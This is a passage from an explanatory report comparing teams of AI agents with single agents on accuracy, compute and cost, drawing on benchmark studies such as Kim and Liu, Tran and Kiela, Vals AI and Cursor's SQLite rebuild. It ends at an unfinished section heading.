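Better organization may reduce the problem. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested three ways of using GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a larger organization that worked in phases solved 78%. They say simple systems tend to get stuck in one line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin. The phased organization explores alternatives first and then has a team check each promising answer. All three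 used the same model, so the difference must come from the organization or from any extra computing power it used.

This gain doesn't fit easily into c(n), which measures the share of agents' time that isn't wasted. Ten agents that all follow the same wrong idea without noticing may send no messages and never wait for each other. They need a reason to try something else, and that changes p.

### Which tasks follow the product

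In the 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*, the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine, which shows where each formula applies. In an additive task, such as shoveling snow, the group's result is the sum of its members' work. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a riddle, one member's success is enough. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain on one rope, every member has to succeed, so the group can do no better than its weakest member.

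Steiner also argued that a group's actual productivity is its potential productivity minus its process losses. These losses come from poor coordination and from members making less effort than they would alone. Coordination efficiency describes the first kind of loss as a share of the total. The second kind may be smaller for agents because, as Lattimer and colleagues note, agents don't have the same incentives and motivations as people.

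Output on **additive tasks** follows the product. In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, Andrew Ng gives the examples of research agents that read many web pages at once and programming agents that work on different parts of a codebase. If each agent reads ten pages an hour, twenty agents read 200, minus duplicates. Ng expects very large numbers of agents to be able to work productively in parallel, though he acknowledges that complex work is difficult to split up.

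**Disjunctive tasks** follow the repeated-attempts formula. Grok 4 Heavy, for example, runs several agents on the same question. The same team can score very differently on additive and disjunctive measures. Chai scored each simulated team on the share of all steps it finished, which is additive, and on the value of the best step it reached, which is disjunctive. In the deepest part of Chai's networks, only about one new step in three improves on the step before it, so a team can keep finishing steps without improving its best result.

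Process losses are different in disjunctive tasks, because a group can lose a right answer it already has. When Azhar and Warren blended the answers of several models, only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from just one model survived. A team that has no verifier and adopts the majority answer will tend to discard the rare success that made the extra attempts worthwhile.

**Conjunctive tasks**, which succeed only if every part does, tolerate errors least. Suppose twenty agents each write one part of a program, and each has an independent 95% chance of getting its part right. On average they get 95% of the parts right, which is the figure the product would use. But if the program runs only when every part works, the chance that it runs is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

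The difference shows up in real projects. Lin, of the programming-tool company Cursor, describes a swarm that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished. In a later project, Cursor had swarms rebuild the database program SQLite and scored them by the share of hidden tests they passed. That score credits each part that works, so it is closer to additive than a user's judgment of a finished browser would be.

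A long job done by one agent can also be conjunctive, if every step has to go right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small improvements in accuracy per step then greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If an agent can't recover from a mistake, raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% means that the task length it can complete half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 690. Under the product formula, this is less than 1% more useful work per hour, but twenty of the less accurate agents might not adequately replace the more accurate one.

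Extra agents can still help a great deal if they check the work part by part. Lorge and Solomon's second formula covers problems with several stages, where a group gets through each stage if any member does. If each of s stages has the same chance p, the group's chance of solving the whole problem is

P = [1 − (1 − p)^k]^s

Suppose the firm has enough money to write each of the program's twenty parts twice. If it produces two complete programs and keeps whichever one works, its chance of success rises from 36% to 59%. If it tests each part separately and keeps the version that works, the chance rises to 95%. Both approaches use the same number of agents and the same amount of work, so the entire difference comes from having a verifier for each part. But if the model cannot write one of the parts at all, p for that part is zero, and so is the chance that the whole program works.

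The missing ability might come from a different model. Imas and colleagues follow the economist Michael Kremer in assuming that a weakness in one essential skill holds back everything else. In their example, a job requires both coding and writing, and a programmer scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives a low score extra weight, so the programmer's overall competence is only 1.8. A firm of any size made up only of such programmers also has a competence of 1.8. Replacing half of them with writers who have the opposite scores raises the firm's competence to 5, because its average score for each skill is then 5.

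## With the same compute, does a team beat one agent?

### Higher spending as an explanation

Teams usually use several times as many tokens as a single agent, so a team can score higher even if its members don't help each other. Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by splitting the job among its workers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. But Epoch AI put Claude Research's token use at 3.75 times that of a single agent, so the extra tokens may explain as much of the 90.2% gain as teamwork does.

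According to Anthropic, such systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens". This could mean that a single agent with 3.75 times the tokens would have done just as well, only more slowly. It could also mean that a single agent couldn't have made good use of that many tokens, because old search results would have filled its context window. In that case, a team is a practical way to get better results by spending more money, even if it gets less out of each token.

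An equal-compute comparison can separate these explanations, but researchers have to choose whether to hold equal all tokens, only reasoning tokens, money or computing time. Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Agents* includes, as an example project, a new evaluation of how agents interact in groups to solve problems, but it doesn't require equal spending.

### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

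Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams on six benchmarks. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026. To equalize compute, they gave the single agent more steps than each team member.

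The results for each benchmark come from Kim and Liu's revised draft of the same study. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | technical jobs on a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
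| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing problems in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | planning how to craft items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |
| Workbench | common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |

The average change across all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. The best result on financial analysis was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the worst result on planning was a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%.

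Kim and Liu read the agents' logs to find out why the results on these two benchmarks differed so much. On the financial tasks, a single agent looked at the news, then at company filings, and ran out of steps before it had covered enough. A centralized team assigned one agent to regulation and news, one to filings and one to the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

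In PlanCraft, making a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, takes three steps: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third did anything necessary, because looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up budget that the single agent used for the task. The team did worse partly because it had to divide every job. An orchestrator free to do a three-step job by itself would probably have lost much less.

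Kim and Liu conclude that whether a team beats one agent depends mainly on whether the task splits into parts. They also scored each benchmark for complexity, and Finance Agent, Terminal-Bench and PlanCraft scored almost the same (0.407, 0.414 and 0.419). Complexity therefore can't explain why teams gained so much on Finance Agent and lost so much on PlanCraft. Splitting is a sensible explanation, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and only one benchmark showed a large gain.

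The small losses on SWE-bench may also understate how badly agents can do when they share programming work. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, computer scientist Diyi Yang says today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Yang blames their lack of social intelligence, not their coding skill.

It is unclear whether compute was equal in Kim and Liu's experiments. They say they matched every system at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 13.6 for the hybrid team. Since the two had similar success rates (46.6% and 45.2%), these figures can be right only if the hybrid team used nearly five times as many tokens. Perhaps the matched budget left out the messages between agents. If the teams did use more tokens, the results where they did worse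 than the single agent are even stronger evidence against them, but some of their gain on financial analysis may have come from the extra tokens.

### What "17.2 times the errors" means

Kim and Liu report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent teams can't have given 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks. When Kim and Liu counted failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as the single agent.

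The difference between the two kinds of team still makes sense. In a centralized team, the orchestrator checks each worker's output before using it. Centralized teams overlooked something they had established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8 to 25.2% for single agents. Adding more structure seemed to cause other problems. Misread messages and conflicting assignments affected 12.4% of the hybrid teams' work, compared with 1.8% of the centralized teams'.

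In the final step, the independent teams joined their agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. That makes these teams much weaker than best@k, which keeps the best of several attempts. Their poor scores are evidence against combining unchecked work, but a firm with a good verifier can't use them to decide whether to run the same job several times.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is a rule about when to use a team. If a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents is unlikely to help. The rule comes from an equation that Kim and Liu fitted to all 260 configurations. Leaving out a small term for duplicated work, the equation gives the effect of team size as

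(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × log(1 + n)

where n is the number of agents and P is the single agent's success rate, converted to a standardized scale. The first part reaches zero when P is 0.17, which Kim and Liu convert back to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the equation predicts that more agents make the result worse.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which would put the threshold anywhere from −0.31 to 0.66 on the same scale, even if the 0.236 were exact. The 0.236 is uncertain too, and was no longer statistically significant once Kim and Liu accounted for the tendency of results from the same benchmark to resemble each other. The single agent's success rate was still a significant predictor by itself, but that mostly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

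The rule also worked on new tasks, which is a better reason to take it seriously. Kim and Liu reported the 45% figure before they added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted the effect of teams in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). But each configuration had only 20 tasks, so the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way. Luck could also produce some of the same pattern, because a model that happens to do unusually well alone will tend to score lower on its next run, whether alone or in a team.

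The table of results also shows that the rule is a poor guide to how much a team helps on tasks below the threshold. Single agents did about equally well on Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent, but the best team gained only 1.7% on Terminal-Bench and 80.8% on Finance Agent. The rule has exceptions above the threshold too. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on the financial tasks, and centralized teams still raised their score by about 70%.

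The fitted equation predicts success rates only moderately well. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. A much simpler equation, which uses only a model's general intelligence score, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and duplicated work barely improve predictions of success rates. They may be more useful for choosing between arrangements. The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a version based on capability alone and 20% for guessing.

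Kim and Liu made more modest claims as they gathered more data. The 2025 preprint covered 180 configurations and four benchmarks, and its equation had an R² of 0.513. It also reported a strong penalty for teams on tasks with many tools, but that penalty shrank from 0.330 to 0.096 on the standardized scale once the other two benchmarks were included. In the published version, they describe the 45% threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". A firm could reasonably use it that way, by trying a single agent on a sample of its work and looking into teams only if the agent often fails.

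### The same number of thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out to control compute more strictly by limiting thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason, excluding the prompt and the final answer. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to outperform a team.

The argument compares what each system has to work with. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to the single agent, and M the messages that a team's agents write from C and pass on. A theorem called the data processing inequality then says that

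I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. Suppose an agent can answer correctly from the messages alone. An agent with the full context could write the same messages, answer from them in the same way and do equally well. The lowest error rate possible with the full context is therefore never higher than the lowest one possible with the messages.

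The proof is sound, but it concerns the best possible use of the information, however much computing that takes. A mathematics problem usually contains all the information needed to answer it, and models still get such problems wrong. A model with limited time might do better with a good summary than with the full text. The theorem also assumes that the messages contain no new information. If each worker runs its own web searches, the team may find facts that the single agent never looked up.

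Tran and Kiela recognize a further exception. If a model makes poor use of a long or confusing context, it effectively works with a damaged version of C. The theorem doesn't imply that this damaged version is better than the team's messages, so a team could do better than a single agent.

They tested these predictions on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a chain. An invented example would be asking which river runs through the birthplace of the architect of a certain museum. The four models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them reasoned from text, without tools. Each team had the same total limit on thinking tokens as the single agent and divided it among its members. The table gives the average share of correct answers over the four models and two sets of questions:

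| Arrangement | How it works | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | reasons once, with the whole budget | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | a planner lists steps, and workers do them in order | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtask-parallel | workers solve separate parts at the same time | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all take the whole question | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
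| Debate | two agents answer, then criticize each other | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent beat every team by at least three percentage points. The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because neither kind of system had enough tokens to reason usefully. At 10,000 tokens, three of the teams had almost caught up. Debate needed 5,000 tokens to reach 42.0%, about what the single agent scored with 1,000 to 2,000. That fits Toby Ord's view that a team can match a single agent but needs more tokens.

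The single agent gained less than one point from the last tenfold increase in its budget. On Ord's view, a team could do better once one agent can't use more tokens, but here the teams only caught up with the single agent. A tie could still be useful, because the four agents in the parallel-roles team work at the same time and could finish much sooner.

The averages hide some differences between models. On the harder set of questions, a single DeepSeek agent got 41.7% right with 10,000 tokens, while the best DeepSeek team got 36.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main comparison, debate scored 45.8% and the single agent 42.8%, a difference within the statistical uncertainty.

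The systems could also use fewer tokens than the limit allowed. With a limit of 1,000, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent produced about 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens per question on average, and the sequential team produced about 480 to 570. Gemini's token counts are approximate, but the single agent seems to have won while using fewer tokens. When Tran and Kiela prompted the Gemini models to analyze the question before answering, the single agent often did even better.

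In the same study, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and a sequential team both answered 265 of 1,175 questions correctly. The single agent alone was right on another 124, and the team alone on 72. The team explored about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent missed. But it also drifted away from the question more often. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team had reached the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

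A perfect verifier choosing between the two systems' answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team. That would take two runs per question, and a second run of the single agent might also have helped. Still, the result suggests that the team had trouble choosing an answer as well as finding one.

### When the context is damaged

To test the exception in their theory, Tran and Kiela damaged the text they gave to Qwen3-30B. They deleted some of the tokens, replaced some with a blank symbol or random tokens, or added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. Each system still had 1,000 thinking tokens.

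The single agent stayed ahead when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced. The two systems were closer at 50%, and the sequential team won at 70%. Random replacement gave the clearest result, perhaps because it adds misleading text as well as removing useful text. The single agent kept a small lead when 70% of the tokens were deleted, and it led no matter how many irrelevant sentences were added.

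The experiment confirms that teams can win at equal compute when a single agent has trouble using its context. But few real documents have 70% of their words replaced at random. Adding irrelevant sentences is much closer to a long job, where old search results and abandoned ideas pile up, and the single agent still won when the experiment did that. Agents also now work for hours, far beyond a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, so the test is weak evidence about a context window that has filled up over a whole day.

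### A study in which teams were more efficient

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They looked for the Pareto front, the set of methods for which no other method is more accurate with the same compute or less. They tested Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The model got 64.3% right when it answered each question once, reasoning step by step.

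The researchers then tried four ways of spending up to about 20 times as much compute:

- In self-refinement, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. This did worse than answering once.
- In self-consistency, the model answers several times and the most common answer wins. It reached 68.7% with ten answers and then stopped improving.
- In debate, several copies of the model revise their answers after reading the others'. Four agents with two rounds reached 70.0%.
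- In mixture-of-agents, several copies answer, a second layer of copies reads all those answers and writes better ones, and so on until one last copy writes the final answer. Five copies and four layers reached 71.4%.

Mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 percentage points higher than self-consistency with comparable compute. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance. But similar patterns appeared with other settings, on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, which is evidence that the effect is real. The advantage also depends on the compute budget, and Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the budget is below about three times the compute needed for a single answer.

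Extra compute helped most on harder questions. Averaged over all the methods, 15 to 20 times the compute raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard questions and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones. That agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less where a single agent already does well. But accuracy on medium questions rose from 53.0% to 61.5%, so their 45% threshold doesn't seem to carry over to this kind of test.

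### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most in what they count as a single agent. Wunderlich and colleagues treat self-consistency as a single-agent method, but it has several copies answer separately and then vote, which is a team under the usual definition. Tran and Kiela's ensemble works nearly the same way, with a judge instead of a vote, and they count it as a team. Wunderlich and colleagues found that copies that read each other's answers do better than copies that only vote. Tran and Kiela's results agree with that at 1,000 tokens, where debate scored 38.8% and the ensemble 33.3%.

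Wunderlich and colleagues let one agent work longer only through self-refinement, which failed. Llama 3.1 isn't a reasoning model, meaning that its developers didn't train it to think at length before answering. Tran and Kiela studied reasoning models, so their single agent could use a larger budget. The simulated debates that Evans and colleagues found inside reasoning models may partly explain how. Wunderlich and colleagues say that their results may not hold for reasoning models. Since today's leading agents are reasoning models, Tran and Kiela's baseline is more relevant.

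The studies also added agents in different ways. Tran and Kiela divided a fixed budget among the agents, so each member of a larger team had a smaller share for thinking. In Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments, every copy wrote a full answer, so a larger team used more compute. Tran and Kiela's teams came closest to the single agent when the budget was large enough for each member to think properly, which is more like the conditions in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments.

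The type of task probably matters too. In a multi-hop question, one wrong fact makes the later steps wrong, and the model may not know a fact it needs. Both Gemini 2.5 Flash arrangements failed to answer the same 714 of the 1,175 questions. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so agents can more easily compare their reasoning and correct a mistake. Kim and Liu similarly argue that voting can cancel out errors on tests with one-step answers, but that errors build up when agents have to act over many steps.

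The studies measure compute differently, but that can't explain why Tran and Kiela's teams did worse. Their measure leaves out the tokens in prompts, which favors teams because agents can read each other's messages without adding to the total. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate computing time, which includes reading. By their formulas and hardware figures, though, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one.

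This makes a big difference for mixture-of-agents. With five copies and four layers, the agents write 16 answers and read 55, counting repeat readings. If all the answers are equally long, the team takes about as much computing time as writing 20 separate answers, but uses about three and a half times as many tokens. Providers usually charge less for reading than for writing, so the firm's bill would fall somewhere in between. A lead of 2.7 percentage points over a simple vote might not be worth that price.

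## Can a team of weaker models match a stronger single model?

A team can beat one copy of its own model and still lose to a better model. A firm choosing between one expensive run and twenty cheap ones needs a comparison across models that includes prices. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, has the figures for such a comparison. Vals AI had OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications.

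Each model worked alone and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a team, a lead agent could hand parts of the job to subagents, up to five at a time. Other agents then tested each finished application by clicking through it. The score is the share of tests passed, averaged over all 50 applications.

| Model and effort | Setup | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
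| Sol, medium | single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| Sol, medium | team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| Sol, maximum | single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| Sol, maximum | team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Opus, medium | single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Opus, medium | team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Opus, maximum | single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Opus, maximum | team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

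At medium effort, Sol alone scored 13.9 points lower than Opus alone. A team of Sol agents reduced that gap to 6.6 points and cost a quarter less than Opus. At maximum effort, the Sol team came within about a point of Opus but cost more than twice as much. Most of that improvement came from the extra effort, since Sol alone at maximum effort already scored 89%.

The firm could roughly match Opus with Sol, but only by paying more than Opus costs. Compared with Sol alone at medium effort, using a team added 7.3 points for an extra $1.85, and raising the effort to maximum added 11.4 points for $3.60. Switching to Opus added 13.9 points for $2.86, the largest gain per dollar.

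These comparisons are rough because each setup ran only once. Vals AI compared each team with a single agent using the same model and effort, and only Sol's gain at medium effort was too large to put down to chance (p = 0.005). The 95% interval for that gain ran from 2.3 to 12.4 points. At maximum effort, the team scored 1.4 points higher with Sol and 3.4 points higher with Opus, while at medium effort the Opus team scored 0.3 points lower. None of the tests compared Sol with Opus. But the intervals extended about 3 to 5 points either side of each difference, so the one-point gap between Opus and Sol's best team could easily be chance, while the 6.6-point gap is probably real.

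The benchmark may also be too easy to separate the best setups. Opus gained nothing from maximum effort when it worked alone, and five of the eight setups scored between 89% and 92%. If few of the tests are hard enough to need a stronger model, a weaker one will seem to match it.

Sol's larger gain fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when one agent already does well. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also reports no significant gain from subagents or parallel agents when a strong model did machine-learning engineering. Teams may therefore narrow the gap between models, because stronger models gain less from them.

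### Small agents against a model four times the size

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, compared two Qwen3 models, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 32 billion. The team consisted of an 8B orchestrator and three 8B workers: a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader. The single agents used the same tools directly.

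The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the single agents and the orchestrator could reason before acting:

| Benchmark | Questions | 8B alone | 8B team | 32B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (jobs that need web search and files) | 165 | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
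| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | 200 | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (expert questions in many fields) | 200 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team answered about 223 of the 823 questions correctly, and the 32B agent answered about 227. The team averaged 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 34.3 for the 32B agent. A firm that only cares about the result could successfully replace the 32B agent with the team.

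But little of the gain seems to come from teamwork. On GAIA and MuSiQue, the orchestrator used its workers often, but a single 8B agent already scored within two points of the 32B agent, so there was hardly any gap to close. The orchestrator never called its workers on AIME, and called them only five times in 198 questions on GPQA.

The likelier cause is the team's memory. The orchestrator worked from short notes, which included its own analysis of the question, instead of rereading everything that had happened so far. When Żywot and colleagues removed this memory, the score fell to 36.7% on AIME and 50.5% on GPQA, almost exactly what the 8B model scored with no tools or workers. A single agent could also keep such notes, but the 32B agent in the table didn't. The team also led by only six problems on AIME, which could be luck.

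*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* now makes a more modest claim. Its abstract on the ICLR conference's website says small teams "consistently outperform" much larger models, but the current paper says they "can outperform" them.

*Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similarly narrow win. A team of 32B models scored 62.2% on the mathematics test GSM-Hard, compared with 60.4% for a single 72B model. According to the paper, the team wasn't necessarily cheaper. Averaged over all the paper's tests, the 32B team did worse than a single 32B agent.

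### Does the stronger model only move to another seat?

Żywot and colleagues conclude that a team's performance depends mainly on the orchestrator's capacity, not the workers'. That could mean the firm still needs a strong model, but only as the orchestrator.

Their evidence for this is mostly about reasoning rather than size, though. On GAIA, an 8B orchestrator with reasoning scored 23.0% with 1.7B workers, 23.0% with 8B workers and 23.6% with 32B workers. Without reasoning, it scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. Replacing the 8B orchestrator with a 32B one helped less than enabling reasoning in the 8B one. Very small workers were good enough, and on these tasks so was a small orchestrator. But a single 32B agent also scored only 23.0%, so GAIA couldn't show much benefit from a larger orchestrator.

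*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a system in which copies of a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, try a task separately and a final agent combines their work. Scores generally rose when the final agent was a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5. On one web-research benchmark, the system scored higher than it would have by always picking the best of eight attempts by the weaker model, so the stronger model must have produced some correct answers that were in none of those attempts.

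*SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators on eight tasks. GPT-5.4 did best on six of them, and a small Qwen3 model was noticeably worse at delegating work and combining results.

Size doesn't reliably predict how well a model coordinates others, however. *Team of Thoughts* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models as orchestrators and chose GPT-5 mini for programming. On its own, GPT-5 mini had solved 64.8% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench test, while DeepSeek V3.2 had solved 76.5%. A team with GPT-5 mini as orchestrator and DeepSeek as an available worker solved 77.9%, only 1.4 points more than DeepSeek alone. On HumanEval+, another programming test, the team scored about a point below its best member.

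The Japanese company Sakana AI bases a product on the same arrangement. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to direct "more powerful frontier agent workers" and reports results level with those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Sakana took the other models' scores from their developers, so the testing conditions may have differed.

All of these mixed teams include a strong model, either as the orchestrator or as a worker. They are therefore good evidence that a firm can use cheaper models for many of the roles, but much weaker evidence that it can do without the strong model.

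### Cursor's SQLite experiment

Cursor's database project tested mixed teams on a much larger job. Its agents had to rebuild SQLite in the programming language Rust from an 835-page manual, without the original code, the tests or internet access. Planner agents divided the job and made the design decisions, and worker agents wrote the code. Lin reports that every mix of models "produced similar quality", but at very different prices. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the costs:

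| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

After four hours, the new swarms passed 73% to 85% of the hidden tests, and all of them later reached 100%. The clearest comparisons keep the same planner and change only the workers. Replacing Opus workers with Composer cut the cost almost fourfold, and replacing Fable workers with Composer cut it ninefold. The cost for Grok is less certain, but *Cursor Agent Swarms* puts it at about $2,500 to $3,000.

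The savings come from using fewer tokens as well as from lower prices. GPT-5.5's workers cost $9,373 and the Composer workers under Opus cost $411, a gap The Decoder attributes almost entirely to pricing. But the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, at least 69% of them by workers, while the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion in total. The GPT-5.5 workers therefore used at least 3.9 times as many tokens as the Composer workers.

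Planner quality also affected the cost. Fable used fewer tokens than Opus to plan, but its Composer workers then needed far more tokens to finish. How the swarm was organized mattered even more. Cursor's older swarm, which used the same models on the same task, had passed only 11% to 77% of the tests after four hours. With Grok 4.5, the older swarm had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the new one.

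Cursor sells access to agent swarms and makes the Composer model, so it benefits from the conclusion that cheap workers are enough. According to The Decoder, Composer performs about as well as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on benchmarks, at a much lower price. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap model can do most of the work, but it provides little evidence about weak ones.

The experiment also had no single agent to compare the swarms with, and no swarm that used Composer as the planner. Those two runs would best answer the firm's question. A Composer-only swarm would have shown whether the job needed a frontier model at all.

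SQLite is also an unusually favorable task. It has a complete manual and millions of test queries with known answers, and the models had probably seen its public source code in training. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out that the tests don't cover file locking between programs or recovery after a crash, which are important parts of a real database. Two versions that both score 100% could therefore differ a lot in quality.

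### The conditions for weak models to match a strong one

In machine learning, boosting combines many predictors that are each only slightly better than guessing into one accurate predictor. *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) works out when a committee of weak language models can do something similar.

They treat a task as a series of steps. At each step, the weak model proposes k possible moves. Critics, which are further model calls, reject the moves that have visible faults. Comparators then judge the remaining moves in pairs, and the system carries out the winner. If the critics' and comparators' errors are independent, the chance that the whole task fails is at most

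L × [B + R + k² · e^(−βm − 2rσ²)]

L is the largest number of steps the task can take. B is the chance that a step falls in a blind spot, where the model never proposes a good move. R is the chance that the model could have proposed a good move but did not in k tries. The last term covers the case where the model proposed a good move but the system chose a bad one. It depends on the number of critic calls per move (m), the number of comparator votes per pair (r), the critic's chance of rejecting a bad move (β) and how far above 50% the comparator's accuracy is (σ).

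For the committee to succeed, four things have to go right.

The weak model must sometimes propose a good move, a requirement Sunkaraneni and colleagues call coverage. More proposals reduce R, just as more attempts raise the chance of success in the repeated-attempts formula. If good moves are very rare, the committee may need so many proposals that the stronger model is cheaper.

The system must also be able to recognize a good move, and generating more proposals doesn't make that easier. Suppose there are 100 buttons, of which 99 are safe, and the model always picks one at random. Almost every proposal is good, but even a million proposals wouldn't show which button is dangerous. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a similar case to prove that a system can produce good moves without being able to identify them. The system needs evidence from another source, such as a software test or a proof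 checker.

With good enough evidence, the risk of choosing a bad move falls quickly as critic calls and votes are added. For example, suppose there are eight proposals, a critic that catches half of all bad moves (β = 0.5) and a comparator that is right 80% of the time (σ = 0.3). With five critic calls and five votes, the last term is about 2.1, so the formula guarantees nothing. With twenty of each, the term falls below 0.0001. This calculation assumes that the critics never reject a good move and that the votes are independent, but votes from copies of one model are unlikely to be independent.

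Each good move must also bring the task closer to completion. Otherwise the committee can choose sensible moves forever without finishing. Even when it makes progress, the risk of failure builds up with every step. The committee has to tell good moves from bad ones along the way, so a test of the finished product isn't enough.

Finally, the proposals need to be diverse enough to avoid shared blind spots. Extra proposals, critics and votes can shrink the other terms, but not the blind-spot term B. Reducing B requires changing what produces the proposals, such as by using a different model, better tools or another way of dividing the task.

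### How far a committee of small models got

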